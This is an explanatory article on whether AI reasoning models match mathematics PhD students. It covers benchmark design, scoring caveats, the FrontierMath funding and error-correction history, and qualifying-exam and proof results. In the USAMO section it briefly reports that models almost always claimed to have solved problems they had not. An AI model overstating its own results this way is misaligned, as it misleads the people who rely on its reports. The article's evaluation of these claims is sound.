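# Whether AI reasoning models match average graduate students in mathematics, and how to judge the comparison

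## Reasoning models, graduate students and what "graduate level" can mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Since then, mathematicians, companies and journalists have often compared such models with graduate students in mathematics. They don't always mean the same thing by this, and evidence for one meaning can be nearly irrelevant to another. Distinguishing these meanings requires some background on how the models work and what graduate students do.

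### How reasoning models differ from earlier chatbots

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A chatbot built on one composes its reply by repeating that prediction many times. The journalist Matteo Wong, introducing an interview for The Atlantic that the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024) reprints, wrote that the original ChatGPT could not add or multiply, yet could solve x + 2 = 4 because it had seen enough examples of algebra. That approach works for familiar exercises, but it works badly when a problem needs twenty dependent steps and the chatbot goes more or less straight to the answer.

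OpenAI changed its training method for o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the use of reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Trained this way, o1 produced a long "chain of thought" before answering, in which it split hard steps into easier ones, corrected errors, and switched approach when one was failing. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this chain. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing per question, so the same model can earn quite different scores depending on how long its operator lets it run.

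The effect on mathematics was large. The 2024 AIME was a fifteen-question exam for the strongest American high school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chatbot model at the time, solved 1.8 questions on average, while o1 solved 11.1 with one attempt per question.

Few people could use that model at first. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, which got about 45% of the same AIME questions right, against 74% for o1. TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained* dates the general release of o1 to 5 December 2024 and the announcement of its successor, o3, to 20 December. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, together with o4-mini, which, despite its higher number, OpenAI (2025) described as a smaller model built for speed and low cost. Both could search the web and run Python programs while answering. These two, along with o3-mini and rivals of roughly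 similar strength from the first half of 2025, are the "o3-class" models.

### What a mathematics PhD involves

In this comparison, a graduate student is someone enrolled in a PhD programme in mathematics. Caltech's *Requirements for a Doctorate in Mathematics* set out a fairly typical American timetable. In the first year, students take core courses in analysis, algebra, and geometry and topology. By the start of the second, they should have passed the qualifying exams required for full-time research. They then take more advanced courses, present a proposed thesis problem to a committee by the end of the third year, and defend a finished thesis by the end of the fifth.

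PhD requirements vary by university, as does the format of qualifying exams. Tulane University's *Ph.D. Program Requirements* give students until the spring of their second year to finish two qualifying exams, and students choose a thesis adviser that year. Brown University asks for five core subjects and a "Topics Exam", and its faculty also look for promise in research before admitting anyone to candidacy. Caltech's qualifying exams are oral and last about an hour. Students receive a list of problems a week ahead and may prepare with lecture notes, homework and the course textbooks, but may not discuss the questions with anyone.

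Between the exams and the thesis, the student reads research papers and tries a first small problem. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who works in combinatorics, explains where such problems come from in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026). Someone writes a paper about a fairly new quantity and lists many questions about it, without having a week or two to spend on each. Some of those questions are probably not very hard, and a beginner who solves one is encouraged by having settled something officially open. The work is still slow, because to extend a recent result the student first has to digest the paper that proved it, find places where the argument might be wasteful, and learn the techniques it relies on.

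The thesis is more demanding. Wesleyan University's *Doctor of Philosophy in Mathematics* requires "a substantial original contribution" that meets the standards of current research journals.

"The average graduate student" covers a wide range of people. One student may be five months into a course on measure theory, while another has spent three years on a single question and may know more about it than anyone else in the department. A test that suits the first student may measure very little of what the second can do.

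### Four meanings of "graduate level"

When someone says that a model does mathematics at graduate level, the claim is usually one of these:

- (a) The model solves problems of the kind that departments set to graduate students. Example: Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, gave o3-mini 58 problems from Peking University's PhD qualifying exams, and it averaged 84.4.
- (b) The model scores as well as a typical student on the same test. Example: *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) puts the best models "on par with human PhD students" in its field, the mathematics of random systems.
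- (c) The model produces a result that would fit in a thesis. Example: Gowers judged that a 2026 model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had produced the equivalent of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".
- (d) The model is as useful as a student to a professor who needs an assistant. Example: the mathematician Terence Tao, who likened o1 to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, later explained that he meant only this.

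Many statements fall between these. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to use their AI models on ten research-level questions, and the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) called this "arguably the moment they finished graduate school". That is closest to (c), but it is better read as a figure of speech than as a measurement, because students don't finish graduate school by answering other people's questions for a week.

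Claim (a) does not imply claim (b), because comparing o3-mini with students requires knowing how students score on the same test. Its 84.4 would put it far ahead of Peking University students if they averaged 60 on those 58 problems, but behind them if they averaged 95. Ju and Dong give no student marks for comparison, and they warn that some of the problems may have been in the model's training data. The term "qualifying exam" also doesn't refer to a fixed level of difficulty. The same survey reports that another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 33% on a different set of algebra problems pitched at PhD qualifying exams. Differences in the models and the grading may explain some of that gap, but it is still a reason not to treat one exam as representative of all of them.

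It is easy to mistake success on graduate-level problems for evidence that a model matches graduate students. The stochastic modelling paper bases its "on par" statement on how models did with course-like problems, then turns to real qualifying exam problems for a more rigorous check. The harder problems do make the check more rigorous, but the comparison still lacks results from students on the same problems.

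Claim (b) does not imply claim (c) either, and mathematics departments already act on this. Caltech's qualifying exams stress "mastery of the basic concepts and theorems" and their application to specific cases, while the later candidacy exam mainly tests suitability for research. The second exam would be unnecessary if passing the first guaranteed passing it. A researcher must choose a problem worth solving, then work on it without an exam's guarantee that an answer exists and that the course has taught the tools to find it.

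A strong exam result is at least some evidence that a person can do research, because the same person had to develop both skills. It is weaker evidence for a model. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that virtually no trained person would make so many basic errors while also coming up with subtle, original and correct ideas. The inference can therefore also fail in reverse, since a model might contribute something worth a thesis chapter and still get a routine exercise wrong.

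Usefulness to a professor, claim (d), is an even looser standard because it depends so much on the professor. When Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT on an open problem in optimization in October 2025, it "kept giving me incorrect proofs". Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back, and within days he had a proof. A model that fails most of the time can be a good assistant to someone who spots the failures quickly, but it may be worse than no help to someone who can't.

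### Terms for reading a score

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and the rule matters as much as the questions.

A final-answer question, such as "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?", is graded only on the number or expression at the end. Someone who notices that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1, 4 and 9 can guess 100², or 10,000, and get full marks. A proof question, such as "Prove that the first n odd numbers always sum to n²", requires the whole argument, so noticing the pattern alone earns little or nothing.

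Some models' scores fall much more than others' when a correct final answer must come with a valid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) took competition problems with final answers and had human judges check whether the models' correct answers came with valid proofs. Requiring a valid proof lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of o3 by almost 30%, although the two models had found similar numbers of right answers. Since graduate mathematics consists largely of proofs, final-answer scores tend to overstate a model's ability at it.

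A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people (the cohort) on the same questions as the model, under stated conditions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend giving a large sample of people the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. They prefer a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That cohort suits their aim of measuring general intelligence, but it would be no use for a comparison with mathematics graduate students. Hardly anyone in it could begin an exam on algebraic topology, so a model could outscore them all with 10% and still score below every second-year PhD student.

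A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 allows a single attempt. If the model has probability p of solving a question on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model solves the first one time in five and never solves the second. Its expected pass@1 is 10%. With ten attempts, its chance of solving the first question rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the same model's expected pass@10 is about 45%.

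The nearest human equivalent to pass@10 is combined coverage, the share of questions solved by at least one person or team in a group. If one team solves questions 1 to 3 out of ten and another solves questions 3 to 5, each has scored 30%, but their combined coverage is 50%. Comparing a model's pass@1 with a group's combined coverage favours the people, while comparing its pass@10 with one student's script favours the model.

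Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt afterwards. Some published scores avoid that assumption by having a procedure choose one answer from many. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per question, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. All three scores are legitimate, but a student sitting the exam hands in one set of answers, so the 74% is the natural comparison.

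Contamination means that test questions, or close relatives of them, were in a model's training data. A model that has met "find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰" with a full solution may do well on "find the last digit of 7²⁰⁰" without being able to handle an unfamiliar problem of equal difficulty. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent competitions, found signs of this on the AIME. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one, often by 10% to 20%. Even new questions can resemble old ones, and eight of the 2025 problems could be found online in similar form. Keeping the problems unpublished helps more, as the research group Epoch AI does with its FrontierMath benchmark. Students also revise from old exam papers, but a score should still predict how well the student or the model does on questions they have never seen.

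Each of these measurements also applies only to the models available when it was made. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1. A fair assessment of o1 may therefore be badly wrong for its successors, and a thesis-level result from 2026 is no evidence that o1 was ever at graduate level.

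## Tracing the claim to its evidence for o1 and o3

Readers can check a headline about graduate-level AI by finding the first document that gives a number, then establishing what subject the questions covered, which people took the same test, how much computing the model used, and who ran the test. OpenAI's launch post for o1 contains most of this information. The December 2024 announcement of o3 contains only some of it, and some facts that change the meaning of o3's best-known score came out as late as June 2026.

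### o1: what the launch post measured

OpenAI made three comparisons between o1 and people at the top of its launch post. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, it placed among the top 500 American students on the AIME, and it beat "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of science questions that includes no mathematics section. The AIME was the only mathematics test of the three, and it compared o1 with high school students. Anyone who concluded that o1 did PhD-level mathematics had combined the subject of the AIME with the comparison group from GPQA.

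The top-500 AIME ranking is also based on a favorable score, 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached only by choosing from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI gives no national ranking for the single-attempt score of 11.1.

Even 11.1 is a very good score, but it is weak evidence about graduate study because AIME questions need only school mathematics, have whole-number answers and require no proofs. They don't cover the analysis and topology that first-year PhD students study. o1 may well have been better at the AIME than many PhD students, few of whom still practise contest problems, but OpenAI reported no scores for PhD students on it. The post's other main mathematics result was o1's 94.8% on MATH, an older set of contest problems, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said the best models already did too well on MATH for it to distinguish between them.

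Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) and tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, despite spending over half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that PhD-level experts in the relevant fields got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified themselves. "PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA therefore means getting roughly two thirds to three quarters of the questions right in one's own science.

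o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question, but on a different selection of questions. OpenAI used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Reusing those checkers' answers as the human baseline would give people a perfect score by construction. OpenAI instead recruited other experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 beat them. This was a proper human baseline, which is more than many later claims about mathematics have. The average does hide a large spread between subjects: o1 got 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry.

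"PhD-level" meant very little for mathematics. Physics questions often involve calculation, so o1's 92.8% in physics is indirect evidence that it could calculate at university level, but choosing one of four options is very different from writing a proof. OpenAI itself cautioned that o1 was more proficient only at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". The post doesn't establish whether o1 could do graduate mathematics, and it isn't evidence that o1 couldn't.

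### How FrontierMath works

The evidence for o3 was much closer to the subject. OpenAI reported o3's score on FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had launched a month earlier with problems from across modern mathematics. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula.

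The problem writers also had to make guessing useless, so FrontierMath answers tend to be large numbers or complicated objects, with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. One published sample involves constructing a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days. Epoch AI tested six leading models at launch, including o1-preview, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

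These rules make grading easy and contamination less likely, but they also limit FrontierMath to final-answer questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the current test conditions. The model can reason and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, within a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words). It then submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

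Reviewers looked for shortcuts but could not find them all. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later OpenAI model solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed. Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but probably not the one the author wanted to test.

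### What 25% of FrontierMath amounts to

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers of problems as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Only Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, and Epoch AI had not yet added it when OpenAI announced o3's score. Around a quarter of the problems at that point were in Tier 1, in the style of undergraduate courses or the IMO. The Fields medallists whose comments accompanied the launch were describing some of the research-level problems, not the whole set.

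This makes a total score of 25% hard to interpret. If 25 of 100 problems were in Tier 1, a model that solved all of Tier 1 and nothing else would score 25%, and so would a model that solved a quarter of the problems in every tier. The first would look like a strong undergraduate or contest student. The second would have some ability on problems meant for advanced graduate students, but also surprising failures on easy ones.

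Results for o3-mini, a smaller version of o3 that OpenAI released in early 2025, don't settle which picture is more accurate. OpenAI said that o3-mini, with Python and a high reasoning setting, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including over 28% of those in Tier 3. If so, easy problems can't account for most of its score. But when Epoch AI ran its own test, o3-mini solved only 11% at the high setting, and at the medium setting it did much better in Tier 1 than in Tiers 2 and 3.

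On either view, a score of 25% on FrontierMath doesn't mean that a model can do 25% of research mathematics, which has no fixed list of problems to take a percentage of. The score depends on the mix of problems, and Epoch AI could have raised or lowered it by including more or fewer from Tier 1. The format also leaves out much of research, because results that are interesting only for their proofs are difficult to turn into problems with answers a computer can check.

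### Why o3 has two scores

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored "a shade over 25%", as Fortune (2025) put it, when other companies' models scored less than 2%. OpenAI qualified the figure at the time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, telling the livestream audience that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, of at most 10%, which attracted much less attention.

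Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, which dates these results to 18 April, says that o3 did worse than OpenAI had first stated. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI had also published the lower figure. But it is fair to say that people remembered the higher score, which the released model couldn't reach.

The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark, OpenAI's with 180 problems and Epoch AI's with 290, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. o3 solved about 10% of Epoch AI's problems, or about 29. Even if all 29 were among the older 180, it would have solved only 16% of those. Most of the remaining difference probably came from extra computing, a better set-up around the model, or changes to the model itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version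 was "tuned for chat/product use" and had smaller compute tiers, as Dataconomy reports. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the production model for real-world use and speed. In Epoch AI's results, o4-mini and o3-mini (at its high setting) both did better than o3, despite being smaller.

The right score to use depends on the claim. The 10% score is a much better guide to what a mathematician could get from o3 in ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The 25% score is relevant to what OpenAI could achieve internally in December 2024 if it was willing to spend heavily on each question.

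### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and few people knew this when the benchmark launched. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement without OpenAI's permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before it announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying for them.

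The withheld set was not ready when OpenAI tested o3, so nobody outside the company could check the 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". The economist Paul Romer went further in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, writing of "the collapse of Frontier Math".

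The more serious of two worries is that OpenAI might have trained o3 on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI staff denied training on FrontierMath material or using it to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI, replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that it had a verbal agreement ruling out training on the problems. One reader replied, "Get that agreement in writing", which seems like good advice. The milder worry is that a company that can see which problems its model fails can raise its score without training on them, by adjusting the prompt, the tools and the computing budget.

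Later models provide some indirect evidence, because Epoch AI could compare the problems OpenAI had in full with those it had held back:

- In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of these and 42% of the rest.
- In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of 48 problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

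Epoch AI found that neither difference was statistically significant, and the two point in opposite directions. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 withheld problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This is fairly reassuring, although the withheld sets are small enough that a modest advantage could go unnoticed. These results also come from models released after o3, and the 25% for o3 remains OpenAI's own result on a test it owned. "Collapse" still seems too strong, since Epoch AI was free to test any model on the problems and published a much lower score for its funder's product.

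### The errors in the problems

A larger problem emerged in 2026. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it had given a random sample of problems a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June and put the final share at 42%:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
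| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The first estimate was too low by a factor of about eight. This may be partly because a reviewer can hardly spend days solving each problem from scratch, and someone who follows the author's argument can easily repeat the author's mistake.

For example, suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but adding these counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the right answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. If the author forgot to subtract the 16, the reference answer is 83. A solver who answers 67 then gets no credit, while one who makes the same mistake as the author gets the point.

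When answers are large and hard to guess, a solver will rarely match a wrong reference answer by accident, so errors in the reference answers mostly lower scores. They lower strong solvers' scores by more points than weak solvers' scores. Let s be the share of problems that a solver gets right, and w the share with a wrong reference answer. If the errors fall evenly across the problems, the recorded score is about s × (1 − w). At w = 0.42, a solver who gets 90% right would record 52%, and a solver who gets 10% right would record 6%. The true gap of 80 points would shrink to 46, and even a perfect solver would record only 58%. The real effect was probably smaller, because an error in a problem doesn't necessarily make its reference answer wrong.

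Wrong reference answers probably lowered earlier estimates of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 in 32 runs. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once across all 32, but the last doubling, from 16 runs to 32, added only 1.5 percentage points. Counting all models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI judged that less than 70% were within reach of the models of the time. Some of the rest were surely too hard for those models, but others probably had wrong reference answers, so correct answers to them would have been marked wrong.

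According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), model rankings were similar after the correction, but scores were higher across the board. It is therefore still reasonable to say that the released o3 was behind o4-mini on this test. The claim that o3 could solve only 10% of such problems is less secure. If every error had made a reference answer wrong, and the errors had been spread evenly, o3's true share would have been about 17% (10 divided by 0.58). The same rough adjustment raises OpenAI's 25% to 43%. Neither adjusted figure is a measurement, so it is sensible to treat o3's old scores as probably too low by an unknown amount. The same caution applies to human results on uncorrected problems, including those from a competition that Epoch AI ran.

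### Scores on the corrected version

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected problems, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The tiers reflect difficulty for people, and the near-equal scores show that the same problems needn't be hard for a model. By September, the top Tier 4 score had risen again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has made two of the 43 Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41.

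| Model | Date of result | Problems | Tester | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six models, including o1-preview | November 2024 | Original set | Epoch AI | Under 2% |
| o3 before release, heavy computing | December 2024 | Original set, 180 problems | OpenAI | Just over 25% |
| o3 as released | April 2025 | Original set, 290 problems | Epoch AI | About 10% |
| GPT-5, single run | October 2025 | Original Tiers 1–3 | Epoch AI | 29% |
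| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected Tiers 1–3 | Epoch AI | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected Tier 4 | Epoch AI | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected Tier 4 | OpenAI | 97.6% |

Part of the rise in scores from the upper rows to the lower ones comes from the corrections. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If every error produced a wrong reference answer, and errors were equally common among the problems the model could and couldn't solve, it would have scored about 61% with correct reference answers. The corrections could therefore account for up to about 23 of the 50 points between its score and Claude Fable 5's, but better models must explain much of the rest. The change since o3 is too large for the corrections to explain, and the best models now score so high on Tier 4 that it can barely distinguish them.

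Even a near-perfect score on Tier 4 doesn't imply similar success on unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 significant open problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that it attempted. Each solution had to be a proof that a computer could check, and the budget was $300 per problem.

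## Checking the test questions and the grading

Qualifying exams consist largely of proofs, but FrontierMath doesn't require any. A more direct way to test whether a model can do what departments ask of PhD students is to give it the same kind of exam and grade what it writes. The grade can still mislead if the researchers chose unusual questions, gave full credit for an answer without justification, or left the grading to another model.

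### Models on qualifying exams

Ju and Dong gave o3-mini qualifying exam problems from Peking University. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* tested o1 and o3-mini on eight past qualifying exam problems from a division of Columbia Business School. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of 100 algebra problems: FATE-H, at about the level of graduate courses, and FATE-X, at the level of qualifying exams or harder. They also gave some of these problems to PhD students and postdocs.

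| Test | Model scores | Who marked the models | Contamination risk | Students' results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peking University PhD exams, 58 problems | o3-mini 84.4 | Probably human experts | Acknowledged, size unknown | None reported |
| Columbia stochastic-modelling exam, 8 problems | o1 94.5, o3-mini 95.75 | The paper's authors | Low, since the problems are private | Only that some scores fell near or below the 60% pass mark |
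| FATE-H, 100 problems | DeepSeek-R1 71% | Mathematics experts | High, since the sources are textbooks, published exams and papers | 73% (PhD students and postdocs) |
| FATE-X, 100 problems | DeepSeek-R1 33% | Mathematics experts | High, for the same reason | 21% (PhD students and postdocs) |

The Peking University result is the hardest to interpret. Ju and Dong had human experts mark a companion set of 100 undergraduate exam problems on a scale of 0 to 5, and presumably did the same for the PhD problems. On the PhD problems, o3-mini did best in algebra and worst in geometry and topology. Ju and Dong suggest that models handle abstract algebra better than geometric intuition. That conclusion only follows if the exams in each field are equally hard for students, which we can't check without student marks.

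*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how much contamination might matter. It tested five models on 272 reworded proof problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. A search with an AI tool found online solutions for 88 of the problems, ruled them out for 126, and was unclear for the other 58. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average mark was only 0.017 higher on the problems with online solutions than on those without, which is not a significant difference. Having a solution online therefore didn't help much once the wording had changed. Ju and Dong don't mention rewording their problems, so memory could have helped o3-mini more, but it probably doesn't account for most of the 84.4.

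Contamination is less of a concern for the Columbia exam, because the division keeps its past problems and solutions private. The authors marked the answers by hand and mostly took points off for missing calculations or proof steps. With a pass mark of 60%, both o1 and o3-mini would have passed easily. The authors base their "on par" statement on these passes because they don't know how past students' scores were distributed. They know only that scores near or below 60% turned up consistently over the years.

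If one student in ten scored 60, the other nine would have to average more than 98 for the group's average to beat o1's 94.5. That seems unlikely on an exam with a reputation for being hard, so o1 probably beat the average student on these eight problems.

There are still good reasons not to accept the paper's statement as it stands:

- The authors selected the eight problems themselves, and all eight come from the stochastic-modelling part of the exam.
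- They knew that they were marking models' answers, which could have made them either stricter or more generous than they would be with students.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chatbot model, scored 84.63 on the same problems. Passing this exam evidently didn't require a reasoning model.
- On a practical task in the same paper, about ordering stock from two suppliers, o1 programmed the inventory rules incorrectly and arrived at absurd cost estimates.

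The evidence covers operations research rather than mathematics as a whole. AI reasoning models are probably better than the average student on written problems in that subject, but "on par with PhD candidates in the field" is too broad a claim.

FATE is the only one of the three with human scores on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1, a rival of o1 released in January 2025, roughly matched the PhD students and postdocs on FATE-H and beat them on FATE-X, going by the model scores Ju and Dong report. These students and postdocs all worked in algebra, so they were probably better at these problems than the average mathematics PhD student. They also had only two and a half hours for five problems, which may partly explain why they did so badly on FATE-X.

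Jiang and colleagues also checked the difficulty of their problems, which few other researchers do. They asked ten algebra professors whether the problems would suit a qualifying exam, and seven replied that the problems were suitable or notably harder than usual.

The same study shows how much the required form of an answer can affect a model's score. In its main test, models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With 64 attempts per problem, o3 solved 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X, and DeepSeek-R1 solved no problems in either set. DeepSeek-R1 could often find a proof but couldn't translate it into Lean, so its score doesn't show that it knew no graduate algebra. o3 wrote its Lean proofs without first writing ordinary ones, so its scores are poor evidence of how well it understood the algebra.

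### Final answers and proofs

In the spring of 2025, reasoning models seemed far better at finding answers than at writing proofs. The strongest AIME students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems over two days and requires full proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested leading reasoning models on that year's problems within hours of the problems' release, and added newer models later. Each model tried each problem four times. Four judges, all with experience at or near the level of a national olympiad team, graded the attempts, with two judges per problem.

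| Model | Average score out of 42 |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 |

Models that did very well on AIME scored close to zero on the USAMO. The USAMO is also harder, so the requirement to write proofs can't explain the whole drop, but the models' errors suggest that it explains a lot. They declared crucial steps "trivial" and assumed that patterns in small cases would always hold, which doesn't lower the score when only the final number counts. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in problem 5, then gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

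These results went out of date quickly. o3, which became available only a few weeks after the competition, scored ten times as much as o3-mini. Because of the delay, o3 could in principle have seen the problems, and its solutions weren't fully anonymous to the judges. Later in 2025, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, as Ju and Dong recount. The study is still good evidence that o1-pro and o3-mini were very bad at olympiad proofs, but not that they were bad at graduate coursework. o3-mini scored 2% on the USAMO and 84% on the Peking University exams, presumably because olympiad problems need an unusual idea, while a qualifying exam mostly tests whether someone can use the theorems in a course. Plenty of PhD students might do badly on the USAMO too, though the study didn't test any.

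*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the gap for later models and harder questions. The benchmark has 77 private problems, ranging from hard oral-exam questions for a graduate course to open research questions. Models can search the web and use mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem marks the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model produced them. Many problems also have follow-up questions with final answers, which a computer marks.

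GPT-5.4, the best model tested, produced a complete proof for 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the final-answer parts. The 26-point gap is only approximate, because the 49% covers 62 problems and the 75% covers 40. The authors had also marked only 39 of GPT-5.4's proofs, so Schmitt and colleagues estimated the remaining marks statistically.

They also report a correlation of 0.51 between final-answer scores and proof marks. Squaring this gives 0.26, so final-answer scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in proof marks. Final-answer scores are a reasonable way to rank models with little effort, but not to decide whether a particular proof is right.

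One problem asks for a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain type, which depends on a whole number g. Its follow-ups ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. A formula that still contains a long sum is enough for the follow-ups, because a computer can add up the terms, but it doesn't answer the main question. One model submitted a formula like this and got two of the three marks.

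### What the labels "undergraduate" and "graduate" mean

Some benchmarks sort their problems into "undergraduate" and "graduate" sets. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports results on 200 undergraduate and 45 qualifying-level proof problems. Every model did worse on the qualifying-level problems, by 17.2 points on average. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5 on the undergraduate set and 48.9 on the qualifying-level set.

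GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than o3-mini, so it would be strange if it really did so much worse on qualifying exams than o3-mini's 84.4. The two tests have little in common beyond the name:

- **Selection.** Kong and colleagues removed problems that models could reliably solve. An ordinary exam keeps its easy questions.
- **Sources.** Besides real qualifying exams, the 45 problems come from graduate textbooks and a contest for college students.
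- **Subjects.** Graph theory accounts for 14 of the 45 problems and analysis for only five. At Caltech, by contrast, analysis is one of the core first-year subjects and graph theory isn't.
- **Marking.** A proof counts only if it is acceptable as a whole. Exam graders give partial credit.

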